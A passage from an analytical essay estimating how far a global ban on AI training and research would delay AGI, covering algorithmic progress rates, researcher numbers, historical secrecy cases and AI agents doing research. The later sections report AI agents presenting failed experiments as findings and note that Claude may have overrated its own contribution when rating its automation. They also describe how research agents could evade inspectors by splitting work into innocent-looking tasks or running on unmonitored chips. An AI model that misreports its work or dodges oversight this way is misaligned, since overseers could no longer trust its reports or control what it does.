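Epoch AI's best guess, covering all stages of training, is 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, though its author says the number might change from one day to the next. Amodei guessed about 4× in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. The table shows the formula's results for the main estimates, with the other illustrative values unchanged and on the assumption that the ban restricts only computation, so methods improve as fast as before.

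| Estimate | Improvement per year | Range | Delay if runs stay at today's size | Delay if runs fall to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | Not given | 4.2 years | 10.5 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× | 2.9 years | 7.5 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 1–50× | 1.2 years | 3.8 years |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 2–50× | 0.8 years | 2.8 years |
| MIRI, catch-up | 20× | 2–200× | 0.5 years | 2.1 years |

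Part of the decline comes from AGI being closer without a ban, since T0 falls from about two years in the top row to one year in the bottom row. Faster improvement also makes a cap less useful. On most of the newer estimates, a training cap with no limits on research would delay AGI very little.

The MIRI figure needs a caveat in the table, because it measures how quickly developers can reproduce, with less computation, an ability that someone has already reached. They can do this by training a small model to imitate a larger one's answers, a technique known as distillation. In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97% of the original model's ability with about 3% of the training computation. Developers cannot distil an AGI before one exists, so the MIRI rate is probably too high for the last stage of progress towards the first AGI.

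A rate of 20× a year may still be right at first. Developers limited to 1% of today's largest run would have to regain today's level of ability before they could go beyond it, and MIRI's draft would still let them use existing models. At 20× a year, regaining that level would take about 1.5 years. If progress then slowed to threefold a year, the delay would be 4 years, compared with 6.7 in the first table. A cap would therefore be more effective if governments also restricted training on the outputs of existing models, though that restriction would be difficult to police.

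### Better data

Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better data. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that the term is misleading for this reason. To test this, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, separated improvements in model design between GPT-2 and OLMo-2, a recent open model, from improvements in training text over roughly the same years. The older text was web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The newer text was drawn from the whole internet, using a trained classifier to pick out the pages most likely to improve a model. The results suggest that most of the progress from 2019 to 2024 came from better data, though Patel and Han call that reading naive.

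If it is even half right, a research ban aimed at algorithms would miss a large part of g. Companies already pay experts to write examples and build practice tasks for models, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on this work. A law against inventing new network designs might not cover a firm that hired a thousand accountants to write down how they check a tax return. To get gb down to 1.5, governments would probably have to regulate data as well, which would affect many people who don't think of themselves as AI researchers.

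### Whether research slows without large experiments

The estimates in the table assume that methods would improve as quickly under a training cap as they did before it. Gundlach and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. They trained small language models, with at most 29 million parameters, and removed well-known improvements one at a time. Most of these improvements had each made training less than twice as efficient. The large gains came from replacing the LSTM, an older network design, with the transformer, whose advantage grew with the size of the run. Epoch AI interprets their results as showing that the transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

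Gundlach and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that the total improvement since 2012 was 3,360-fold for a typical large run of 2023, which used about 10²² FLOP. They attribute 88% of it, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and to a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, two changes whose benefits depend on the size of the run. For someone limited to 10¹⁶ FLOP, the improvement over the same years may have been only about 20-fold.

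Some of what looks like research progress is the result of larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a developer who invented nothing new, but trained a bigger version of the same modern transformer each year, would appear to improve by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs. A freeze would end that part of the improvement even if every researcher stayed at work. Removing it from their overall rate of 2.1× a year leaves roughly 1.3×. At that rate, a freeze would delay AGI by about 16 years. This estimate is crude, and it rests on a very long extrapolation, since their largest experiments were thousands of times smaller than the runs they draw conclusions about.

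Their finding also matters less for a high cap than for a low one. MIRI's proposed cap is nearly a hundred times the size of the training run for which they calculated the 3,360-fold gain, so a developer who obeyed it would still get the full benefit of the transformer. People with very few chips, such as a small group working in secret, would lose the most.

It is also unclear whether researchers could still make discoveries without large experiments. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Ideas can also fail at small scale but work at large scale. Training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason at length would probably have been a waste of effort, and the technique became valuable only once models were much larger. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling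 Now* argues that most of the clever ideas of recent years would not have appeared if computation had never become cheaper, because people found them by trial and error and described the process more neatly afterwards.

A cap on computation would probably have to be very low to prevent discoveries like the transformer. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced it, puts the training of its larger model at 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 1/400 of the level at which MIRI's draft would require a developer to ask permission. In 2025 Peter Barnett, who co-wrote the draft, examined 36 innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He estimated that about half would still have been possible if nobody had been allowed more than eight H100s, or more computation than it took to train GPT-2.

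A training cap alone would therefore probably slow research somewhat, but not stop it. Researchers could still run thousands of small experiments, but they could not test which results hold at frontier scale, so they would spend a good deal of effort on ideas that do not. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, one participant guessed that heavy limits on computation alone would in many cases delay AGI by 15 to 30 years. With the illustrative values and runs at 1% of today's largest, a delay that long would require methods to improve by only 1.3× to 1.7× a year. Barnett's result makes it hard to believe that a shortage of chips alone would slow progress that much. A ban that also drove most researchers out of the field might.

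### What one breakthrough would do

A single discovery that makes training J times as efficient shortens the wait under a ban by ln J / ln gb years, so it saves more time when the ban has slowed ordinary research more. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that the transformer was worth 7.2×. Another discovery of that size would bring AGI forward by 1.8 years if methods were otherwise improving threefold a year, and by 4.9 years if they were improving 1.5× a year. In the slower case, the longest delay in the first table would drop from 21 years to 16.

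The size of such a jump is also very uncertain. The 95% interval for the transformer runs from 3.3× to 45.7×, and a jump at the upper end would shorten the delay by more than nine years at the slower rate. Gundlach and colleagues, who let the advantage grow with the size of the training run, estimate a 352× gain from the switch from LSTMs to early transformers. A discovery that large would reduce the 21-year delay to about 6.5 years.

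Historical average rates of progress already include the transformer, so adding a breakthrough to them risks counting it twice. But if Gundlach and colleagues are right that most progress comes from rare changes of design, a steady average would poorly describe progress under a ban. If ordinary research improved methods by only 1.2× a year, and training runs were 1% of the size of today's largest, the delay would be about 49 years without a major discovery. It would be about 17 years if one person made a discovery that improved methods by 352×.

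## Researchers who could carry on, and AI systems that could replace them

The chance of such a discovery during a ban depends partly on how many people are still looking for one. Very few people have built a frontier model. Scher and colleagues estimated how many by counting the contributors that companies credit when they release a model: 470 for OpenAI's GPT-5, 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5, 559 for Meta's Llama 3, and 544 for three Chinese models combined. Allowing for companies that publish no such list, they estimated that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. The table gives their estimates for this and wider groups.

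| Group | Estimated size |
|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Probably hundreds |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | About 5,000 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | About 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | About 1 million |
| People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions |

The figure for critical people rests mostly on received opinion. Scher and colleagues support it with a remark by David Luan, who ran Amazon's AGI laboratory in 2025, that he would trust fewer than 150 people "with a giant dollar amount of compute" to develop a frontier model. Total staff at frontier companies also grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, according to estimates cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). If technical staff grew at the same rate for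 even one more year, the 5,000 would now be 10,000 or more.

A long ban would also have to address students who could later become AI researchers. MIRI's draft therefore forbids governments from supporting either prohibited research or the teaching of it.

### How much fewer people would slow research

Cunningham and colleagues start from a standard economic model of innovation, which links the number of researchers to the pace of progress. In this model, the percentage by which methods improve each year is proportional to

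L^λ / A^β

L is the number of researchers and A is the efficiency methods have already reached. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers produces less than twice the progress, for instance because people duplicate each other's work. If β is above 0, discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones.

The next table shows the model's estimates of how much a ban would slow research if it drove people out of the field. It sets λ at 0.5, ignores β, and otherwise uses the values from the earlier illustration, with training runs held to 1% of today's largest.

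| Research effort that continues | Improvement in methods per year | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3× | 6.7 years |
| 50% | 2.2× | 10 years |
| 10% | 1.4× | 25 years |
| 1% | 1.1× | 82 years |

Losing half the researchers would delay AGI by only a few years. A ban would have to remove 86% of research effort, or 63% if λ were 1, to slow the improvement of methods to 1.5× a year. The long delays at the bottom of the table therefore require a ban that almost everyone obeys.

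These numbers are rough. Cunningham and colleagues say it isn't obvious how people, AI systems and experiments combine to produce progress, so λ could be well above or below 0.5. The table also treats all researchers as equally productive. If a few hundred people are responsible for most advances, it matters much more whether those people stop than whether 90% of the field does.

### Where the researchers are

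A ban covering only the United States and China would reach most of the leading researchers. MacroPolo, an American think tank, traced the careers of people whose papers appeared at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, in 2022. Among the top fifth, 42% worked in the United States, down from 59% in 2019, and 28% worked in China, up from 11%. Nearly half of this top group earned their first degree in China. The share of the group working abroad fell from 55% to 42% over the same three years.

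Conference authors are not always the people who build frontier models, and these data are four years old. But the models come from even fewer places. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), companies produced more than 90% of notable AI models in 2025, with China leading in research and the United States in notable models. A government looking for people with frontier experience could start with the payrolls of perhaps a dozen companies.

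### Knowledge that people carry in their heads

Sociologists use the term tacit knowledge for skills that people learn by working together and find hard to write down. In the early 1970s Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. None of them managed it from published sources alone, and every laboratory that succeeded had been in contact with someone who had already built one.

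The US government lost knowledge of this kind after 1989, when it stopped making Fogbank, a secret material used in nuclear warheads. It kept few records, and the experienced staff retired. When it needed more Fogbank in the 2000s, engineers spent years and tens of millions of dollars relearning the process. They eventually found that the original workers had unknowingly relied on an impurity in one of the ingredients, and that modern purification was removing it.

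Training a large AI model involves some of the same craft. Engineers at Meta published their logbook from OPT-175B, a language model they trained over about two months in 2021 and 2022. Hardware failures forced them to restart the run by hand at least 35 times. When the prediction error shot up, they returned to an earlier saved copy of the model and adjusted the settings, largely by judgement. Companies now publish less about such work. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, the amount of data or the length of training for several of their largest systems.

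If a government suppressed a paper, another researcher might find a copy or rediscover the result. Rebuilding a team that had dispersed would probably take much longer. The economist Fabian Waldinger studied the long-term effects of losing scientists at German and Austrian universities. After 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scholars, who made up roughly 15% of mathematicians, physicists and chemists. Allied bombing later destroyed many university buildings. Some departments lost many scientists and others none, and bomb damage also varied, so Waldinger could compare the effects of losing scientists with those of losing buildings.

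Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, while losing 10% of its buildings reduced it by only 0.05. Bombed departments had recovered by the 1960s, but those that lost scientists were still behind in 1980. Losing an outstanding scientist did the most damage, because such people attract other good scientists.

The finding that the damage lasted probably applies to AI better than the comparison with buildings does. An AI researcher can test very few ideas without chips, whereas a mathematician in 1935 needed little equipment. While German departments declined, science continued elsewhere, so their students could read new work from abroad and visit the people doing it. A global ban would close the leading groups everywhere, so the damage to the field might be greater.

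There are also reasons to expect less damage. AI researchers keep much of their knowledge as code, which a successor can run without fully understanding it. A skilled team can also reconstruct a secret method from very little information. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length, and kept most of the technique secret. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well. But DeepSeek's engineers already had years of experience with large models, which a new group would lack.

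### Moving to wherever the work is legal

If only one country banned AI research, many of its researchers could continue abroad. Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger studied what happened when Jewish chemists fled Nazi Germany for the United States. Patents by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields, compared with the fields of other German chemists. Most of the increase came from people new to those fields, so the émigrés had continued their work and also drawn others into it.

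Harsh treatment can also push an expert towards a rival. In 1950 the US government withdrew the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, who had helped to found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, because it suspected he was a communist. It kept him in the country under restrictions for five years and then deported him to China, where he led the missile programme.

A global ban would leave researchers few places to emigrate to. The German chemists moved to a country with strong universities, a large chemical industry and plenty of students, but an AI researcher who left California or Beijing for one of the few states outside the ban would lose access to most of their colleagues and to very large clusters of chips. Their knowledge would still be valuable to the new host, but they would produce results more slowly there.

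Researchers could also stay at home and work remotely. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires someone in another to operate chips in a third. Their draft makes each government responsible for stopping its part of such an arrangement, so none could claim that the offence happened elsewhere.

Governments could also try to keep experts from leaving. In 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. The American government has some legal power to restrict travel too. In 1981 the Supreme Court let it revoke the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was exposing agents abroad. Revoking the passports of thousands of people who had done nothing similar would be a much greater step, and other democracies might refuse to do it.

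Scher and colleagues would monitor the employment of people who used to do restricted research. They also suggest offering these people work, as the International Science and Technology Center did for Soviet weapons scientists from 1994. When Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists, about a fifth said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Those who had received Western grants were less willing.

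Researchers who would consider moving may not actually move. But if 1% of the 5,000 people at the top AI companies accepted such an offer, the host would gain 50 experienced researchers, about a quarter as many as DeepSeek credited on its V3 model. Paying all 5,000 a million dollars a year to do something else would cost $5 billion a year, which the governments behind a treaty could afford.

### Whether a law that people can evade still deters them

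A researcher with a laptop and a few rented chips would be hard to catch. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, calls checking compliance with a research ban one of the weak points of MIRI's plan. This matters because criminologists generally find that the risk of getting caught deters people more than the length of the sentence does.

Supporters of a ban therefore rely more on researchers' ambitions than on their fear of prison. Scher and colleagues expect most researchers to want to remain "law-abiding, gainfully employed citizens", and suggest that governments start by restricting funding and publication. Someone who worked on AGI illegally could not publish the results, recruit students or mention the work in a job application. AI researchers also have plenty of other well-paid jobs open to them.

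Scientists have accepted limits on their work before. At a conference at Asilomar in California in 1975, biologists agreed not to carry out some of the most dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA, such as cloning genes from highly infectious organisms. They agreed partly because they shared the concern about the risks. Many AI researchers have similar worries. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, from AI that outperforms people. But someone who expects AGI to cure cancer might see a ban as an obstacle to a moral duty.

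He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, shows how this kind of deterrence can fail. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese rules from 2003 forbade using genetically altered embryos for reproduction but carried no criminal penalty. Official investigators found that he had forged an ethical approval and deliberately avoided supervision. Several American scientists had known of his plans, and some advised him against them, but none made them public.

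He Jiankui cared a great deal about recognition. He had hired a publicist, prepared videos and submitted a paper to *Nature*. The desire to publish, which is supposed to keep researchers within the law, encouraged him to break the rules because he thought the world would admire the result. It also exposed him, because he had to reveal the work to get recognition for it.

A court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. China later made it a specific crime to implant edited embryos. In 2019 a Russian biologist, Denis Rebrikov, said he intended to edit embryos too, but the Russian health ministry called the idea premature and he went no further. For at least six years after the twins' birth, the only other publicly known child born from an edited embryo came from He Jiankui's own project, although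 many laboratories had the necessary tools.

Although thousands of scientists obeyed the rule, the one who broke it, He Jiankui, changed the lives of three children and their families. A single offender in AI research could have a far larger effect. If they found a method that made training hundreds of times as efficient, anyone with enough chips could use it. They would also be harder to detect, because their experiment would need no patients or clinic and would not produce a child. But He Jiankui worked under rules without criminal penalties, and a ban that threatened prison from the start might have stopped him.

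### AI systems that do research

The argument so far has assumed that AI research depends on human researchers, but figures Anthropic published in September 2026 suggest that this is becoming less true. Its Claude models "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* "Led" means that the model can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was either at this level or at the one below, where Claude does large parts of a task under close direction. None of the work was fully autonomous. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that about 30,000 AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps, were working at the company at any one time.

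Anthropic largely relied on Claude to measure how far Claude had automated the company's AI research and development. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation. Claude might overrate its own contribution, and outsiders cannot check the ratings without seeing the records.

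Assuming the ratings are right, research would go about 1.35 times as fast if Claude completed its 26% share of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before. Claude's help with the remaining work could raise this figure, while time spent checking its output would lower it. Human code review had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but probably not twice as fast, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) notes.

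Staff are not reliable judges of the speed-up either. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, criticises an earlier Anthropic report on this point in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR says its own research shows how difficult it is to get well-calibrated answers from such staff surveys. It also warns that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

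### What AI agents still do badly

AI agents looked much less capable as researchers in an independent test. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use, and chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results on a six-point scale, as they would for a leading conference.

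Both papers failed clearly, with scores of 2 and 1. Yet the agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the colleagues Kirgis et al. surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

The agents mainly lacked judgement. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both abandoned promising ideas after small, weak tests, then presented the failures as findings. When AI reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats instead of changing direction. Each left more than half its budget for model use unspent. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same faults.

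Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they might have favoured their own approach to the question. Newer models may do better. More importantly for a ban, Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much frontier progress depends on open-ended research. Agents have already outperformed human experts at narrower tasks with a clear score, such as finding faster ways to train a small language model. If most improvements come from trying thousands of variations and keeping the best, today's agents could contribute a lot without writing good papers.

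The results fit Anthropic's figures reasonably well. Much of the work at an AI company is engineering, and a human supervisor can supply the judgement that the agents lack. For now, a person with good ideas and many agents can probably do work that used to need a team. Some of the tacit knowledge in Meta's logbook, such as how to recover a failed run, may already be less scarce, but knowing which experiment to try next still seems scarce.

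### Whether the process can speed itself up

Better AI can find better methods, and better methods produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop becomes strong enough to accelerate progress with no additional researchers or training computation. Their condition is that the product of three numbers must exceed 1:

(return to research) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of better methods on AI capability) > 1

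Each number is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. If the product of the numbers is below 1, each improvement leads to a smaller one, and growth gradually slows unless people add more researchers or chips. If it is above 1, each improvement leads to a proportionally larger one.

Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capability in points on an Epoch AI index that combines many tests. They calculate that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest a gain of about 9% per point since the first coding agents appeared. At 9%, a ten-point rise would make research about 2.4 times as productive, compared with four times at 15%. The 9% estimate is rough, partly because it relies on these reports, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is increasing.

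Under a ban that froze the number of researchers and the size of training runs, progress would tend to slow over time below this threshold but could accelerate above it. If progress accelerated, the formula used earlier would overstate the delay, because it assumes a steady rate of improvement.

A ban that cut training runs sharply would interrupt the loop, at least for a while. Existing models could still help to find better methods, but nobody could lawfully use those methods to train a stronger model immediately. Methods would have to improve about 200-fold before a new model under MIRI's cap matched GPT-4.5. That would take nearly five years if they improved threefold a year, or 13 years if they improved 1.5-fold a year. Until then, the boost AI gives to research would stay fixed.

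A shortage of chips could also weaken the loop. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If agents need that many experiments to make discoveries, a shortage would limit them as it limits people. Acceleration might also remain narrow, with AI improving quickly at optimising code but slowly at work that is harder to score. That would not bring AGI much closer, since AGI requires both kinds of work.

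Even a fixed boost could greatly shorten the delay. Suppose a ban stopped 99% of research effort, but each remaining researcher used AI agents to do the work of ten people. Effective research effort would be 10% of its former level, and in the illustrative table the delay would fall from 82 years to 25.

### From controlling training to controlling inference

A training cap doesn't restrict AI agents that do research, because they run on models that have already been trained. To stop agents from finding the methods that would eventually make a small training run dangerous, a government would have to control how people use the models they already have.

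Politicians and companies have begun to propose rules of this kind. Amodei proposes that companies wait before using new models to build their successors, which would be a temporary control on inference. The halt to AI-led development that Casar describes would be another. Both would work best with large companies that run their models in their own data centres and keep records of what the models do.

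Checking compliance would be harder for research done by AI systems than for training. Scher and colleagues note that chips need to exchange far more data during training than during inference, at least with 2025 methods. Inspectors could therefore connect groups of chips with slow cables, which would make large training runs impractical but still allow inference. Slow cables would do little to stop AI systems from doing research, because thousands of agents can work separately and exchange short messages.

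Inspectors would have to look at the content of the work. AI companies already scan for users who seek help with biological weapons, but AI research is much harder to distinguish from ordinary activity. A request to make a program run faster might come from a bank, a video game studio or someone designing a new training method. A user could also divide a project into hundreds of innocent-looking tasks. Anyone who read enough of these exchanges to enforce the ban would also see medical questions, business plans and private conversations.

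As a fallback, MIRI's draft requires owners to switch off their chips when inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing. When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft in 2025, they thought existing models probably could not do enough research to matter much. If agents can now do most of the engineering, inspectors might have to invoke this rule often, and hospitals and businesses would lose access to AI that the draft was meant to let them keep.

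Small groups of chips would be harder still to control. OpenAI designed its downloadable gpt-oss-120B to run on a single 80-gigabyte chip such as the H100. Under MIRI's draft, someone could keep 16 H100s outside a monitored facility, run a copy of the model on each, and have every copy work on several problems at once. Those agents would be much weaker than the ones at Anthropic, but no company would keep records of what they did.

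## Publication and money

A group running such agents would also have most of what AI researchers have published. A ban on publication would keep new results from spreading, but nobody could take back the papers, code and models that people around the world have already copied.

### What a secret group could start from

A model is hard to withdraw once its parameters are public. In 2023 Meta offered the parameters of its first Llama models only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted the files on an internet forum, and people were soon running the smaller versions on laptops. Many companies now deliberately release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. DeepSeek released R1 with a paper explaining how it had trained the model. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, released OLMo 2 with its training text, its code and copies of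 the model saved at intervals during training, which together come close to full instructions for building it.

Someone who starts from a downloaded model also avoids repeating the computation used to train it. DeepSeek put the cost of turning its earlier model V3 into R1 at $294,000, compared with about $5.6 million for training V3. Both figures exclude staff and failed experiments, but a secret group could avoid many of those failures by reading the paper.

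Estimates vary on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI put the gap at about a year in late 2024 and at about three months, on average, in October 2025. Both figures predate the models of 2026, and scores on standard tests may overstate how capable open models are.

A ban would make even a short lag between open and closed models take much longer to close. In the earlier illustration, training runs grow fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, so developers' effective computation grows 15-fold. A three-month lag is therefore about a twofold difference in effective computation, and a one-year lag is a 15-fold difference. A secret group that could match but not exceed the training runs behind today's open models, and that improved its methods 1.5-fold a year, would need about 1.7 years to make up a three-month lag and 6.7 years to make up a one-year lag.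 If it stole a closed model's parameters, it would have that model at once. Governments would therefore have to guard closed models' parameters as well as stop new research.

### What happened when scientists lost touch

The First World War gives some of the best evidence on what researchers lose when they stop receiving each other's results. Foreign journals arrived late, organisers cancelled international conferences, and after the war Allied scientists boycotted their colleagues from Germany and its allies. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) traces the citations in papers from 160 leading journals between 1900 and 1930. The share of scientists' references that went to recent work from the enemy side fell by about 85%, relative to recent work from their own country. Scientists kept citing the enemy's pre-war research, which suggests they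 were unaware of the new work rather than unwilling to cite it.

Iaria and colleagues compared scientists who had relied on leading research from the other side, such as American biochemists, with scientists who had relied on research from their own country, such as American biologists. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30% compared with the biologists'. Scientists who were cut off also did less work that earned Nobel nominations and introduced fewer new terms that later appeared in patents. Among those affected, the output of the more productive half fell 5 to 15 times as much, in absolute terms, as that of the less productive half.

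If ending publication slowed progress in AI methods by the same 30%, methods that had been improving threefold a year would improve about 2.2-fold. With training runs held to 1% of today's largest, the delay would rise from 6.7 years to about 10.

The true effect could be larger, because the biochemists could still read American journals, whereas a worldwide publication ban would leave each group with only its own results. But the leading AI companies already publish little and would lose less than universities would. The number of papers is also a rough measure of progress.

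Secrecy during the Second World War had a similar effect on inventors. From July 1940 the US Patent Office could order applicants to keep an invention secret, and disobeying soon carried a penalty of up to two years in prison. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied the more than 11,000 applications that received these orders, about one in 25 of those filed during the war. The office lifted nearly all the orders together in November 1945, so an invention from 1940 had usually stayed secret for years and one from 1945 for only months. Gross compared each with other inventions of the same type and year. Among companies outside the government's wartime research programme, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940. Most of the difference came from citations by inventions made three or four years afterwards,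 and it then faded. The field apparently lost a few years of follow-up work to secrecy, but inventors did not permanently forget the ideas.

Gross found no such effect for companies inside the research programme, perhaps because they could get permission to share secret inventions with one another. An AI ban that let a few approved laboratories share results in secret might likewise slow everyone except those laboratories.

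The orders did keep technology secret. New technical words from the titles of secret patents did not become noticeably more common in other patents and in books until 1945. But the Patent Office knew whom to silence because inventors had applied for patents. An AI researcher with a new training method doesn't have to apply for one. The country was also at war. In April 1946, after the war had ended, the US Army wanted to relax the wartime restrictions where it safely could, according to a statement described by APS News (2024). Governments enforcing an AI ban might have to maintain secrecy for decades in peacetime.

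### The physicists who stopped publishing

Nuclear physicists tried to keep their work secret before any government asked them to. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, thought of a nuclear chain reaction in the 1930s and persuaded the British government to keep his patent on it secret. In early 1939, after the discovery that uranium atoms can split, he tried to stop physicists outside the dictatorships from publishing on the subject. Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* that Szilard and his friends suggested physicists still send papers to journals, which would record who was first but delay printing. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately.

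Enrico Fermi, Columbia University's leading nuclear physicist, at first answered "Nuts!" but later agreed to go along with the majority. Prominent British physicists also agreed, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris did not. It had already published the news that splitting uranium releases neutrons, which a chain reaction needs, and it thought a bomb was many years away. Its members also expected someone else to break the agreement and take the credit, which might cost them funding. As far as they knew, only two refugees were behind the plan.

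Other physicists therefore kept publishing for about another year. A January 1940 review of the subject cited nearly a hundred papers. In April, the American physicist Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control what American journals printed, according to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of the bomb project. This censorship came late but still covered some of the most useful discoveries. Weart's list of unpublished findings from the spring of 1940 includes the production of plutonium, the possibility of separating enough uranium-235 for a bomb, and the suitability of carbon as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons so that a reactor can sustain a chain reaction.

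Fermi's unpublished carbon measurement would have exposed a mistake in the German project. In 1941 Walther Bothe measured graphite, a form of carbon, and wrongly concluded that it would not work in a reactor. The Germans relied on heavy water from Norway instead, and the Allies sabotaged the supply. Historians disagree about how much Bothe's mistake mattered.

The absence of new papers also revealed the Allied work. Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist who had helped to discover that uranium sometimes splits on its own, noticed that recent American, British and German journals contained nothing about fission. He concluded that scientists there were working on it in secret, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet effort. Pais (1990), in *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs*, reports that Stalin summoned four leading scientists that November and then approved a project. The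 letter's influence is uncertain. Igor Golovin, who took part in the Soviet project, thought it might have played some role, but Soviet spies had also reported on the British work.

Open publication had prompted a similar appeal a year earlier. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941) called for military work on atomic energy and cited recent papers, most of them from abroad. Published research had therefore helped Soviet scientists see that a bomb might be possible. When the papers stopped appearing, one of these scientists became convinced that other countries were building a bomb.

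After an announced ban on AI research, a halt in publication would be weaker evidence of secret work, since everyone would expect the papers to stop. It would be stronger evidence if researchers stopped publishing on a subject that was still legal, particularly if this happened in only one country. Even then it would be hard to interpret, because companies already keep methods secret from competitors.

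Censors also cannot easily predict how much a skilled reader will work out from a summary that seems harmless. In the autumn of 1945, nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania began holding seminars on how the atomic bomb worked. They started with the government's official report and used their own knowledge to work out details it had omitted (Physics Today, 2012), then prepared their notes for publication. An official description of which AI methods were illegal might give a similar starting point to anyone who wanted to rediscover them.

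### Whether American courts would allow a publication ban

The US government has twice gone to court over publications of this kind without getting a lasting ruling. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. The government sued to block the article under the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out.

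Judge Robert Warren blocked the article. He reasoned that wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously damage free speech, but that wrongly ruling for it could contribute to nuclear war. Six months later a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter with much of the same information. The government dropped the case and the magazine published the article, so no higher court decided whether the judge was right.

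The second case was about an encryption program written by Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley. The export rules on munitions required him to get a licence before publishing it, and he sued in 1995. A federal judge held that code was speech, and in 1999 an appeals court agreed by two votes to one that the licensing rules were unconstitutional. The court then withdrew its decision so that more of its judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules first and the rehearing never took place.

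Someone would certainly challenge a US ban on publishing AI methods in court. The government would probably rely on the reasoning of Judge Robert Warren, who in 1979 temporarily barred The Progressive magazine from publishing an article on hydrogen bomb design. Nobody doubted then that hydrogen bombs worked, but a judge in an AI case would have to accept a disputed forecast of what other people might eventually build with a particular paper. A treaty wouldn't solve the problem, since the Supreme Court held in 1957 that international agreements cannot override constitutional rights.

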